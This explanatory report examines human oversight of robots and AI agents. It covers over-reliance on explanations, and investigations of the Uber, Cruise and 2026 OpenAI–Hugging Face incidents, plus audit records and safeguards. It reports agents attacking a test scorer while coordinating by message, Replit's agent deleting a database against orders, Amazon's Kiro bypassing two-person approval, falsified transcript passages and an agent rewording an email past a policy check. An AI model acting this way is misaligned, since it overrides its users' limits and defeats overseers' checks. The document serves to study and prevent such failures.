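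In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. The model in the first study was several generations old. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be harder to find, and people would have even more reason to expect the next answer to be right. An investigator who asks a robot's language model what happened is in much the same position as these participants.

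### Attention and workload

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. The paper also gives an example of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A buyer who compared only accuracy would not see that one system needs nearly a third more review than the other.

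A better interface can save time without making people appropriately cautious. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for reviewing the recorded actions of a computer-use agent, which clicks and types on websites for its user. The twelve participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with the new interface. But when they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent had been correct. With so few people, both figures are very uncertain. If they hold up, the interface saves time but makes missed errors more dangerous, because a confident reviewer has little reason to look again.

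People watching an agent live also have to divide their attention between its actions and its stated reasoning. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), seven participants had trouble following the web page and the agent's messages at the same time, and most relied mainly on its reasoning to find faults. One participant, who had turned off the preview of actions on the page, didn't notice that the agent had put four croissants in the shopping cart. An agent's stated reasoning may omit such mistakes, so a supervisor who has time to watch only one panel should probably watch the page.

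*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) recorded similar lapses when people supervised agents on websites designed to manipulate users. Some missed details because the view of the page was small, some watched the conversation instead of the website, and one was less vigilant because an agent was doing the work. The numbers are too small to rank these causes, but a hospital display with a large text panel beside a small camera picture would make the first two more likely.

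Checking more doesn't always help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes another team's controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible error. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault. Someone overseeing the medicine robot would make the same mistake by confirming that it is moving, has battery power and reports no errors, without checking whether the person on its list exists.

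*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a case study in which a person worked with AI agents running X-ray experiments. The person caught 12% of the agents' errors in each of the first two runs and 26% in the third. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person often found results that made no scientific sense, especially in plots. This wasn't a controlled comparison, and some errors may have needed no human attention because another agent had already caught them. Still, the results suggest that people should spend their limited time on the outputs they understand best. A nurse, for example, would mostly check the drug, the ward and the patient, and rarely the robot's log.

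In most of these experiments, people had no other tasks. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, a 2026 study of robot supervision, used a more realistic set-up. Twenty people monitored a four-legged robot exploring outdoors, responded to any alerts, and sent the robot to a new point when it needed help. At the same time, they had to check whether it had labelled objects correctly. Explanations need testing under similar conditions, because people handling several tasks may not read an explanation that helped people who had only one.

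### When checking is worth the effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that explanations help in some experiments and not in others because people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against what they gain by checking. If the task is easy, they can check the answer without an explanation, so the explanation adds little. If the task is hard but the explanation is easy to follow, reading it takes less effort than doing the task alone, and people use it to catch mistakes. If the explanation is as hard as the task, they may accept the answer without checking it.

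The experiments in that paper supported each part of this account. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was harder. Over-reliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand and fell when the researchers paid a bonus for good work. In a separate test, participants gave up money to work with an AI whose explanations were easier to understand, which gave the researchers a measure of effort that didn't depend on how often people made mistakes.

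A simple calculation shows how this could work for the hospital supervisor. Checking is worthwhile if

(chance of a fault) × (chance that the check finds it) × (cost of missing it) > cost of checking

Suppose she thinks that 5% of the robot's unusual turns are faults and that a check would find 80% of these. Suppose also that the result of missing a fault, such as a late delivery, is as bad for her as losing 200 seconds of work. A check is then worth 0.05 × 0.80 × 200 = 8 seconds of her time. If she has to open the corridor camera and compare it with the robot's list, the check takes 20 seconds and she won't do it. If the screen already marks the listed person on the camera picture, the check takes 2 seconds and she will.

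But an explanation can also change her estimate of the chance of a fault. If a fluent sentence convinces her that only 1% of the turns are faults, a check is worth 1.6 seconds of her time, so she skips even a two-second check. The same screen could make checking ten times faster and still lead her to check less often. This may be what happens when explanations increase over-reliance.

The account fits the older successes reasonably well. Nobody could tell the two Breakout agents apart by watching them play, so the map allowed a check that would otherwise have taken a new experiment. Mercado and colleagues' display made it easier to compare a plan with the commander's intentions. The robot-failure study supports the account less strongly, because its explanations made diagnosis easier but gave people no errors to catch.

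The rover experiment is harder to explain by this account. Comparing ten actions with the requirements of six missions is tedious, and the critique did much of that work, so people should have used it to reject the wrong predictions. They may have had too little to gain, since the study paid participants $10 to $12 and its description mentions no bonus for accuracy. People who spent longer on the critiques rated the correct missions higher, by about 0.2 points per extra minute, but they may simply have been more careful. Because explanations of this kind are easy to find after the event, researchers testing the account would have to measure the effort and the reward beforehand and predict who will check.

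Recchia and colleagues offered some participants a £6 bonus and saw no significant effect. But the bonus depended on whether another AI could learn from a person's questions, not on whether the person's own answers were correct. That gave people little reason to check a particular answer more carefully, so the result is weak evidence against the account.

A more serious limitation is that the account explains whether people check, but not whether the check works. The people who researched answers online and those who reviewed the coding agent all made an effort, yet many ended up confident and wrong. In the formula, their chance of finding a fault was close to zero, so making the same check easier would have saved time but caught nothing. An easier check helps only if it gives a different result when the action is faulty, as comparing the robot's list with the camera picture does.

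A hospital can test its own screens for this before it relies on them. It would plant faults in recorded deliveries, include some wrong explanations, have supervisors do their usual other duties during the test, and count the faults they caught and the fault-free trips they stopped. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 60% to 80% in the share of faults caught, the hospital would need about 80 planted faults for each version of the screen. It would need more if only a few supervisors reviewed them all, because one person's answers tend to be alike.

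## Explaining accidents afterwards and correcting the system

Suppose the supervisor misses the fault, and the medicine robot hits a patient who steps out from behind a linen trolley. The hospital takes the robot out of service and asks an investigator what happened. She can't help this patient, but every other robot in the fleet runs the same software, and the engineers will use her answer to decide what to change.

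### What an investigator has to recover

The corridor camera and position log show that the robot turned at the trolley at its normal speed and hit the patient. They don't show why, because the video would look the same whether the sensors missed her, the tracking software dropped her from its list, the planner left her too little room, or the wheels kept turning when the planner had chosen to wait.

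To tell them apart, the investigator has to recover six things:

- what the robot perceived, from the stored laser and camera data;
- what it believed, including when and why each entry on its list of nearby objects changed;
- which goal was active, such as delivering insulin or returning to the charger;
- which options it weighed, and how each one scored;
- what it did, meaning both the commands it sent to the motors and the movement that followed;
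- what the people around it knew, including what the supervisor's screen displayed and what staff had already reported about the robot.

The investigator can compare these records much as the supervisor compared the list, the camera picture and the path in the straight corridor. She also has the scores, which the supervisor's screen didn't show. If the list contains the patient and "wait" scored slightly worse than "turn", the fault is in the planner's penalties.

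In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box", the robot equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It continuously stores sensor data and relevant data about the robot's internal state, so that investigators can find out how and why the robot caused an accident. At 2 kilobytes each, the 576,000 entries of internal data from an eight-hour shift would take up about 1.2 gigabytes, which fits easily on a cheap memory card.

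Deciding what is relevant is harder before anyone knows what the accident will be. If a recorder stored the list of objects but not the reason for each deletion, the engineers would see that the patient had vanished from the list but would have to guess why. A recorder inside the robot also can't show where the supervisor was looking.

### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had recorded how its software's assessment of the scene changed, so the US National Transportation Safety Board could reconstruct the sequence. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists the changes with timings to fractions of a second.

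| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
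| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The wrong labels were harmful mainly because the software stopped using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever the label changed. One second of history would have shown that the pedestrian was moving across the road, but each change left the software with a single position, from which it could not calculate any movement. The software also could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was not near a crosswalk.

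At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the design allowed. The software then delayed braking for one second, as designed, because Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. When the delay ended, the car could not avoid a collision within its braking limits. The design reserved maximum braking for collisions it could prevent, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit her at about 39 mph (63 km/h).

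The video alone would have misled investigators about how visible the woman was. On the forward-facing recordings, she appears only about two seconds before impact. When police repeated the scene under the same lighting, an officer driving the car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away. That officer was driving at walking pace and knew what to look for, but NTSB investigators at the site also found that visibility was much better than the video suggested.

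Records also contradicted the operator's statement to investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet. The tablet had logged no interaction near the time of the crash, and her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. The inward-facing camera recorded her looking down from about six seconds until one second before impact.

#### What could have been known in Tempe

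An attentive operator could have seen the woman about 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was 74 metres away. At 20 metres per second, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped in about 59 metres. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named the operator's distraction as the probable cause.

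A written explanation on the tablet would have been useless to someone looking at her phone. The label had changed three times by about 3.8 seconds before impact, and an audible alarm then might just have given her time to look up and brake. Nobody knows how often such an alarm would have sounded on harmless trips.

Uber's engineers had a better opportunity to discover the rule about memory months earlier. Their cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely met people crossing between junctions, which the company trained them for. An engineer who replayed one of those encounters and asked why the software predicted no movement could have found the rule. Managers had a similar chance to spot problems with the operators, because every car had a camera facing the operator. But they seldom checked the recordings, and the investigators found no sign that anyone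 had reviewed those of the operator in the crash.

### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

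Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the sequence from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering firm Exponent. The taxi's collision software had wrongly detected an impact on the side of the car. The design treated pulling out of traffic as the safe response to such a collision, so the manoeuvre was reasonable given that error. The taxi could have faithfully explained that it was clearing the lane because it had detected a side impact, even though no such impact had happened.

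The false belief came from incomplete sensor data. According to Exponent's findings, quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian*, the woman was mostly hidden from the lidar sensors just before the impact. They could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the tracking data placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

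Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent found the taxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. This is true of only part of the sequence. In Koopman's timeline, the taxi lost track of her two seconds before it hit her and classified her correctly only intermittently after that. An investigator who relied on the Axios summary alone would look for the fault in the wrong place. Exponent also found no failed hardware or software, so a search for a broken part would have found nothing.

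Nearly five seconds before the taxi hit the woman, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but its software didn't account for a possible collision between them. Immediate braking when she entered the taxi's lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have avoided contact. After the impact, her feet and lower legs stayed visible to the left-hand camera, but the taxi never identified her. It eventually stopped dragging her because its wheel was slipping against her body. Without the wheel slip, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

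#### What the remote staff could have done

Cruise had remote assistants in Arizona, and the car connected to them within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already dragging the pedestrian. It had started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped, too soon for any explanation to help a person prevent it. If the car had stayed still and sent its conclusion ("side impact, about to pull over") with the left-hand camera picture, an assistant could have compared the two and refused permission to pull over. Koopman argues for a brief wait of this kind, even if it blocks traffic.

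What the assistants knew is less certain. According to notes cited by Koopman, they saw the woman thrown onto the bonnet, heard the bumps and saw the car already pulling over. Fortune (2024) reports that the internal investigation couldn't establish exactly what they saw that evening. A recording of their screens might have settled this.

The explanation then took hours to reach the people who could act on it. The assistants described a "minor collision", and Cruise's incident team graded it accordingly. At 3:45 the next morning, someone first wrote clearly in the company's crisis channel that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the time Cruise briefed regulators and the press, but the company's first two written reports to the federal road safety regulator omitted it. Cruise kept its other cars on the road until California suspended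 its permits on 24 October, so passengers and pedestrians were exposed for three weeks to cars that could make the same mistake.

Koopman warns readers to assume that both commissioned reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, and parts of the technical report are redacted. The facts in these reports that embarrass the company are therefore probably the most reliable.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026

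Engineers have to use the records from a robot or car to work out why it acted as it did. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, by contrast, left messages to one another and written reasoning that investigators could read directly. OpenAI invited researchers from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to examine them.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to carry out the attack mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they could not pass honestly. They also acted on the belief that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, but METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented this check.

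The agents' messages are fairly good evidence of motive because other agents read them and acted on them, whereas private reasoning might have had no effect. However, METR found falsified passages, all of them minor, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and a small share of the communication was missing from its data. Three people had six days on site to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes.

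People had more time to intervene in this case than in the other two. The agents began messaging one another on 8 July, and the attack started on 11 July. Some agents wrote that the attack lay outside their assigned task but joined in anyway. Anyone who had read the messages between those dates would have had enough information to stop the test. The people who set the tasks could have removed one cause even earlier by checking that each task had a solution, though this is difficult because it isn't always obvious whether a weakness in a program can be exploited.

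METR did not examine how OpenAI investigated the incident or what OpenAI planned to change. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a fuller investigation should establish, among other things, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably address the cause. METR expects such an investigation to take weeks or months.

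### What users could not see, stop or undo

Investigators examined these three accidents unusually thoroughly. Most failures of software agents are recorded only in a news report and a database entry. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 kinds of breakdown between people and agents. They also recorded whether a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions or handed over the task and let the agent lead.

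All 12 kinds occurred in both arrangements. When the agent worked alone for longer, the same breakdown took a different form, and the people affected could do less about it. Three of the examples show how much this varied:

- A journalist whose chatbot declared its love for him in 2023 could see every message as it arrived and could close the window.
- A company founder learned that Replit's coding agent had deleted his production database only after the deletion was complete. He had told it to make no changes.
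- Amazon's agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The people who lost the service had never used the agent, so they had nothing to watch and no button to press.

After the deletion, Replit's agent gave a frank account of what it had done, including that it had no permission. Requiring the founder to confirm every deletion would have protected him even if the agent had explained nothing. Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends heavily on how someone has set up the agent, not only on the model inside it. An investigator therefore needs the permissions and approval settings at the time of the accident as well as the model's version.

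The collection can't show how common such failures are, because it contains only publicised incidents. The search also missed some of these. When the researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 228 incidents and caught roughly three quarters of those in the two databases. None of the 23 needed a new category, which suggests that the list of breakdown types is more complete than the count of incidents. The incident reports rarely included details of what the agent needed approval for or whether it ran in the background, so the researchers could divide the cases only into low and high autonomy.

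### Records that can settle a question

A long log can still omit what an investigator needs to know. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company's agent that reads customer records and sends an email disclosing something it shouldn't have. The log shows both actions but omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier version of the email, that the agent had changed the text and tried again, and that a person had approved the second attempt. Without those steps, an investigator can't tell an ordinary email from one that got round the policy.

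They set five conditions for a record that can support a verdict:

- It contains the actions that matter, with enough detail to reconstruct them. A note that the agent queried a database is of little use without the query and the result.
- It covers the whole run, including failed attempts, retries, approvals and tasks handed to other agents.
- It contains what is needed to decide whether the agent broke a rule.
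- It traces responsibility from the user through each agent and tool to the result.
- It makes tampering detectable.

The third condition means that even a detailed log may not show whether a rule was broken. Suppose the hospital has a rule that the medicine robot may enter an isolation ward only after a nurse approves. If the log has no field for approvals, the investigator can't tell whether any entry into the ward broke the rule. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable from the record. The remedy is to write down the rules first and then work out which log fields are needed to check each one.

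They describe four levels of protection against tampering. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At the third, a hash (a short code calculated from an entry's contents) links each entry to the one before, so changing one entry breaks the links after it. At the highest, a digital signature also lets outsiders verify the record without trusting the system that made it. The Hugging Face transcripts show why this matters for agents that can write to their own records. But a signature proves only that nobody has changed the entry since it was signed. If the medicine robot signed an entry about a person who was never there, the signature would still be valid.

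Checking each action before it runs and storing a tamper-evident record added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds in Nian and colleagues' tests. That delay is negligible for an agent that sends emails, but a motor controller that updates every few milliseconds would need a different method.

Their framework deliberately focuses on actions and leaves out most of what happens inside the model. That would help an investigator find out who had approved an email, but a robot needs records of both its actions and its beliefs. In the Tempe crash, a complete record of actions would have shown that the car braked too late, but only the record of its beliefs showed why.

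Complete records also intrude on the privacy of people around the machine. The medicine robot's cameras film patients in corridors, and its log shows who received which drug. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 30 experts who saw a real conflict between complete records and privacy, one that engineering alone can't resolve. The options it lists include separate layers of records, role-based access, and different storage periods for routine data and evidence. A hospital might delete ordinary video after a day and keep the minutes around any sudden stop for a year. But it would then also delete near misses in which the robot didn't stop, and those might have been the best warning.

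### From a finding to a repair

An explanation of an accident has practical value when people can use it to decide what to change. Uber changed several parts of its system before it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, and each change could have introduced a new fault.

| Part | What the investigation found | What Uber changed | New fault to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and prediction | A new label wiped out the object's history | The software keeps earlier positions | Two objects pass close together and exchange histories |
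| Planning rule | The car delayed braking, and didn't brake hard if it couldn't prevent the crash | It brakes at once, even if only to reduce the impact | Hard braking for hazards that don't exist |
| Controller | Braking force could build up only slowly | It can build up four times as fast | The car behind has less time to react |
| Supervision | One operator, looking at a phone | Two operators, and a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away | Operators get used to the chime |

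The one-second delay is the most shocking detail in the NTSB's account, but removing it would not have been enough. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 43 mph. A rough calculation, which ignores any lag in the brakes, gives these impact speeds:

- about 35 mph if the car had braked at once, with braking allowed to build up by 5 metres per second squared each second, as the old limit required;
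- about 23 mph if it had braked at once under the new limit of 20.

An impact at either speed would have been less severe than one at 39 mph, but it could still have killed her. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the car avoided her once its perception and prediction software had been repaired. The new software classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking with more than four seconds left.

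Replaying the accident is the easiest test of a repair to pass, because the engineers know exactly what will happen. Volvo, which built the car, ran a more demanding test of its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are more informative than a single success, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors and the real system might have done worse.

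Engineers also have to test the repair on trips where nothing is wrong. Uber shortened the braking delay in stages and watched for needless hard braking before removing the delay. It reported no increase in false alarms. By then it was testing its cars at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, whereas the fatal crash happened on a 45 mph road. The result may not hold at higher speeds, where the software has to react to objects further away.

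A few weeks without a false stop are only limited evidence that a repair worked. If a repaired robot had a 1% chance of a false stop on each delivery, it would still complete 300 deliveries without one about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). After 300 clean deliveries, a hospital can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but it would need about 3,000 to be as confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

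Repairs can interfere with one another too. Uber had switched off Volvo's braking system because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. To switch it back on safely, Uber had to change its radars' frequency and work out with Volvo when each system would have priority.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled software that, according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed where it was. A car that always stays put won't drag anyone, but it may block an ambulance or sit in fast traffic after a collision that only scratched a door. Koopman suggests that public anger about stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move so readily. Testing the repair therefore means simulating both minor side collisions and people trapped under the car, and counting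 how often the car wrongly moves or wrongly stays put.

A repair to a goal is harder to test, because the system may find a new way to score well. Suppose a developer responds to the Hugging Face attack by giving agents credit for reporting that a task is impossible. If agents get 1 point for solving a task, 0 for failing and 0.3 for reporting that it is impossible, an agent that maximises its expected score will give up on every task it has less than a 30% chance of solving. The developer could give the credit only for tasks that are impossible, but would then need to know which ones those are. A fair test would include both solvable and impossible tasks, and measure how often agents give up on solvable ones and whether they still attack the scorer.

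The medicine robot's tracking software deleted the patient two seconds after she stepped behind the trolley. The engineers could make it keep people on its list for ten seconds instead. But if 200 people a shift step out of the robot's view and leave, waiting eight extra seconds for each would take about 27 minutes. The robot may also start to steer around people who are no longer there, which is the fault the supervisor caught in the straight corridor. Alternatively, the engineers could have the robot slow down, move to where it can see behind the trolley, and delete the entry only if the space is empty. They would have to replay the accident with this change, and then replay a few hundred ordinary trips past trolleys to find out what else it affects.

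## Whether safety-critical systems should be required to explain themselves

A hospital can choose between a medicine robot that explains its actions and one that doesn't. Regulators could take that choice away by requiring explanations. The argument for doing so has five premises:

- A goal-driven system chooses its own means.
- Testing can't foresee every harmful choice it might make.
- An explanation can reveal a harmful choice before the harm happens.
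- A person who has the explanation can act in time.
- No other safeguard does this as well.

A goal-driven system chooses its own means by definition. There is also good evidence that testing has limits, since robot models that completed at least 98% of their tasks mostly reached for the wrong object once researchers changed the instruction. Explanations can reveal a harmful choice when they use the same numbers and symbols that produced it, as a planner's do, but the stated reasoning of driving models has only a modest influence on where the car goes. The time available to act on an explanation varies even more, from hours for a rover team to about a second for a driver. People also often accept wrong outputs even when they have an explanation.

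The argument therefore applies to only some systems, and even then it depends on the claim that other safeguards would not prevent the same injuries more cheaply. If a speed limit or a longer trial did so, a legal duty to explain would be hard to justify.

### Formal verification and fixed limits

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property in every situation its model allows, which is a certainty that no number of tests can give. For instance, engineers could prove that the medicine robot's controller always cuts power to the motors within 50 milliseconds of a signal from the stop button.

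The proof covers only the property someone wrote down. Engineers could prove that the robot always meets its two-metre delivery condition, even though it sometimes parks behind the wall. They could also prove that the stop button always works, but a robot that detours around its supervisor still satisfies that property, because nobody presses the button. Proofs are also much harder for networks that use camera images, because nobody has a formal definition of what a patient looks like in pixels.

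Fixed limits on speed, force and distance apply to any action the robot picks, so a cap on pushing force would protect the drip stand. The best-known limits for cars are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). One of its rules sets the least distance a car must keep from the car in front:

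d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rule assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at a during its response time and then brakes at only b_min, while the front car brakes at b_max. Suppose both cars travel at 15 metres per second, ρ is half a second, and a, b_min and b_max are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The rear car then has to brake if the gap falls below 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1 = 25.7 metres.

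An auditor can check every number in this rule before the car drives, and nobody has to read anything while it is driving. That makes the rule a better safeguard than an explanation when the car has only a second to react. RSS also requires cars to be careful where something blocks their view. A robot with a similar rule would slow down at the linen trolley because somebody might step out, whether or not the patient was still on the robot's list.

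But the rule uses the software's own estimates of what is ahead and how fast it is moving. If the software misclassifies a stopped lorry as a road sign, the rule won't enforce a safe distance from it. Limits on movement also don't stop the robot from taking insulin to the wrong ward, because it can do that at a safe speed.

### Statistical testing

Testers can catch a failure in a long trial even if no one knows its cause, as long as the failure happens often enough and they count it. If they record whether a nurse received the insulin, and not just whether the software marked it as delivered, they will soon notice the robot behind the wall.

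Rare injuries are harder to rule out by testing. Suppose a hospital group runs 20 robots that each make 50 deliveries a day, or 1,000 in all. To be 95% confident that fewer than one delivery in 100,000 injures somebody, the group needs about 300,000 deliveries without an injury, which takes 300 days. If the maker updates the software every month, each version completes only about 30,000 deliveries. Even if none of them injures anybody, that shows only that the rate is below one in 10,000.

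The hospital could count some of the evidence from earlier versions, but only if it knew that the update hadn't changed how the robot behaves near people. A good way to find out is to compare the two versions' reasons for the same choices.

Trials also miss failures that look like successes, as with the robot that avoids its supervisor and the one that follows blue doors.

### Models people can inspect

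Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that developers should build models people can understand, instead of adding a second model to explain one they can't. A second model that always matched the original would make the original unnecessary, so the explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it matches 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user can't tell which.

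An added explanation model can also predict the original model's outputs correctly using factors the original didn't use. Rudin's example is software that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most such models use age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race in the data, an explanation model could predict the same outputs from race, and its explanation to a judge would then wrongly give race as the reason. Similarly, an added model could correctly predict the medicine robot's detours around its supervisor but wrongly attribute them to crowding.

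Rudin disputes the assumption, often made by developers, that readable models are less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict rearrest, needs more than 130 inputs. According to Rudin, it is no more accurate than a model with three rules based on age and past crimes. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she tried differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to read the results helped her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. A model with more inputs also gives clerks more chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries contains at least one mistake about 73% of the time (1 − 0.99^130).

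Rudin has proposed a rule that would let people use a black-box model for a high-stakes decision only if they prove that no readable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that such a rule would rarely, if ever, allow a black box.

This would suit the medicine robot's planner, where an engineer can read and change the penalty for passing a person. It is much less practical for the robot's vision, since nobody has a patient detector simple enough to write as three rules. Rudin's best examples use tables of meaningful data, such as ages and past crimes. She acknowledges that interpretability is much harder to define for images, though she thinks developers can build some of it in without losing accuracy. Even a readable planner makes a harmful plan if the vision software leaves a patient off the list it supplies.

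*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can improve users' working understanding of a system and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. This is more plausible for a doctor who can compare the explanation with her own examination than for a supervisor who has two seconds to decide. Rudin's objection doesn't apply to explanations that use a planner's own penalties and list of objects.

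### What explanation adds

The table compares these safeguards against the five ways in which pursuing a goal can lead to harm.

| Source of harm | Formal verification | Fixed limits | Statistical testing | Inspectable model | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal rewards the wrong thing | Misses it, because the proof takes the goal as given | Reduce violent harm only | Catches it if testers measure the intended result | Shows the goal to anyone who thinks it through | Shows what scored well |
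| Wrong goal learned in training | Misses it unless someone can define the right goal formally | Reduce violent harm only | Catches it if tests remove the misleading cue | Shows it, but is hard to build for camera images | Shows it only if faithful |
| False belief | Misses it if the proof assumes correct sensing | Cover hidden people better than misidentified ones | Catches common errors | Misses it | Shows it if someone compares the belief with the scene |
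| Damage the goal doesn't mention | Covers only the damage someone listed | Reduce force on any object | Catches it if testers count the damage | Shows that a penalty is missing | Shows it if the system represents the damaged object |
| Avoiding interruption | Can prove that the stop button works | Miss a detour | Misses it unless tests move the supervisor | Shows the cost assigned to a stop | Shows it if faithful |

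The claim that no other safeguard works as well as explanation is too strong. A limit on a robot's force protects a drip stand better than an explanation does, because the limit works even when nobody is watching. If the robot's goal rewards the wrong thing, an engineer can find the fault by reading the objective before the robot moves.

Explanation has its clearest advantage when the robot has a false belief, because it lets someone compare what the robot has registered on this trip with what is in the corridor. A separate bumper or a second laser could stop the robot without any explanation, and in a live emergency that would often be better. But the engineer would still need a record of the robot's beliefs to identify which component to repair. Monitoring software that compares those beliefs with the camera picture needs the same record, even if no person ever reads it.

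Explanation can't replace other safeguards, but it is worth adding because it catches some failures they miss.

### When proven reliability matters more

Even a useful explanation may not justify using a less accurate system. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) discusses several philosophers who consider reliability more important than explanation. The most influential, Alex John London, made this argument about medicine in 2019.

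London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood. Trials had shown that the drugs worked. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, but trials eventually showed that this was false. London concludes that where people understand the causes poorly, they should test a system on a specific task, approve it for that task, and not give up accuracy for an explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice".

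Suppose an opaque robot makes 10 dangerous errors in 100,000 trips and supervisors stop 10% of them, which leaves 9. If an explainable robot makes 15 errors in the same number of trips, supervisors have to stop more than 6 of them (40%) for it to be safer. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, people rejected only about 38% of a language model's wrong answers. That was a different task, but a hospital shouldn't assume that its supervisors will do better. When a car has to brake within a second, a supervisor may be able to stop almost none of its errors, so the more accurate system should be preferred.

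London's argument depends on reliability figures that apply where people will use the system. One of his own examples shows how such figures can mislead. Researchers trained models on hospital records to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. A neural network was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. These patients did die less often in the hospitals studied, because the hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the network to decide who needed intensive care could have sent patients with asthma home.

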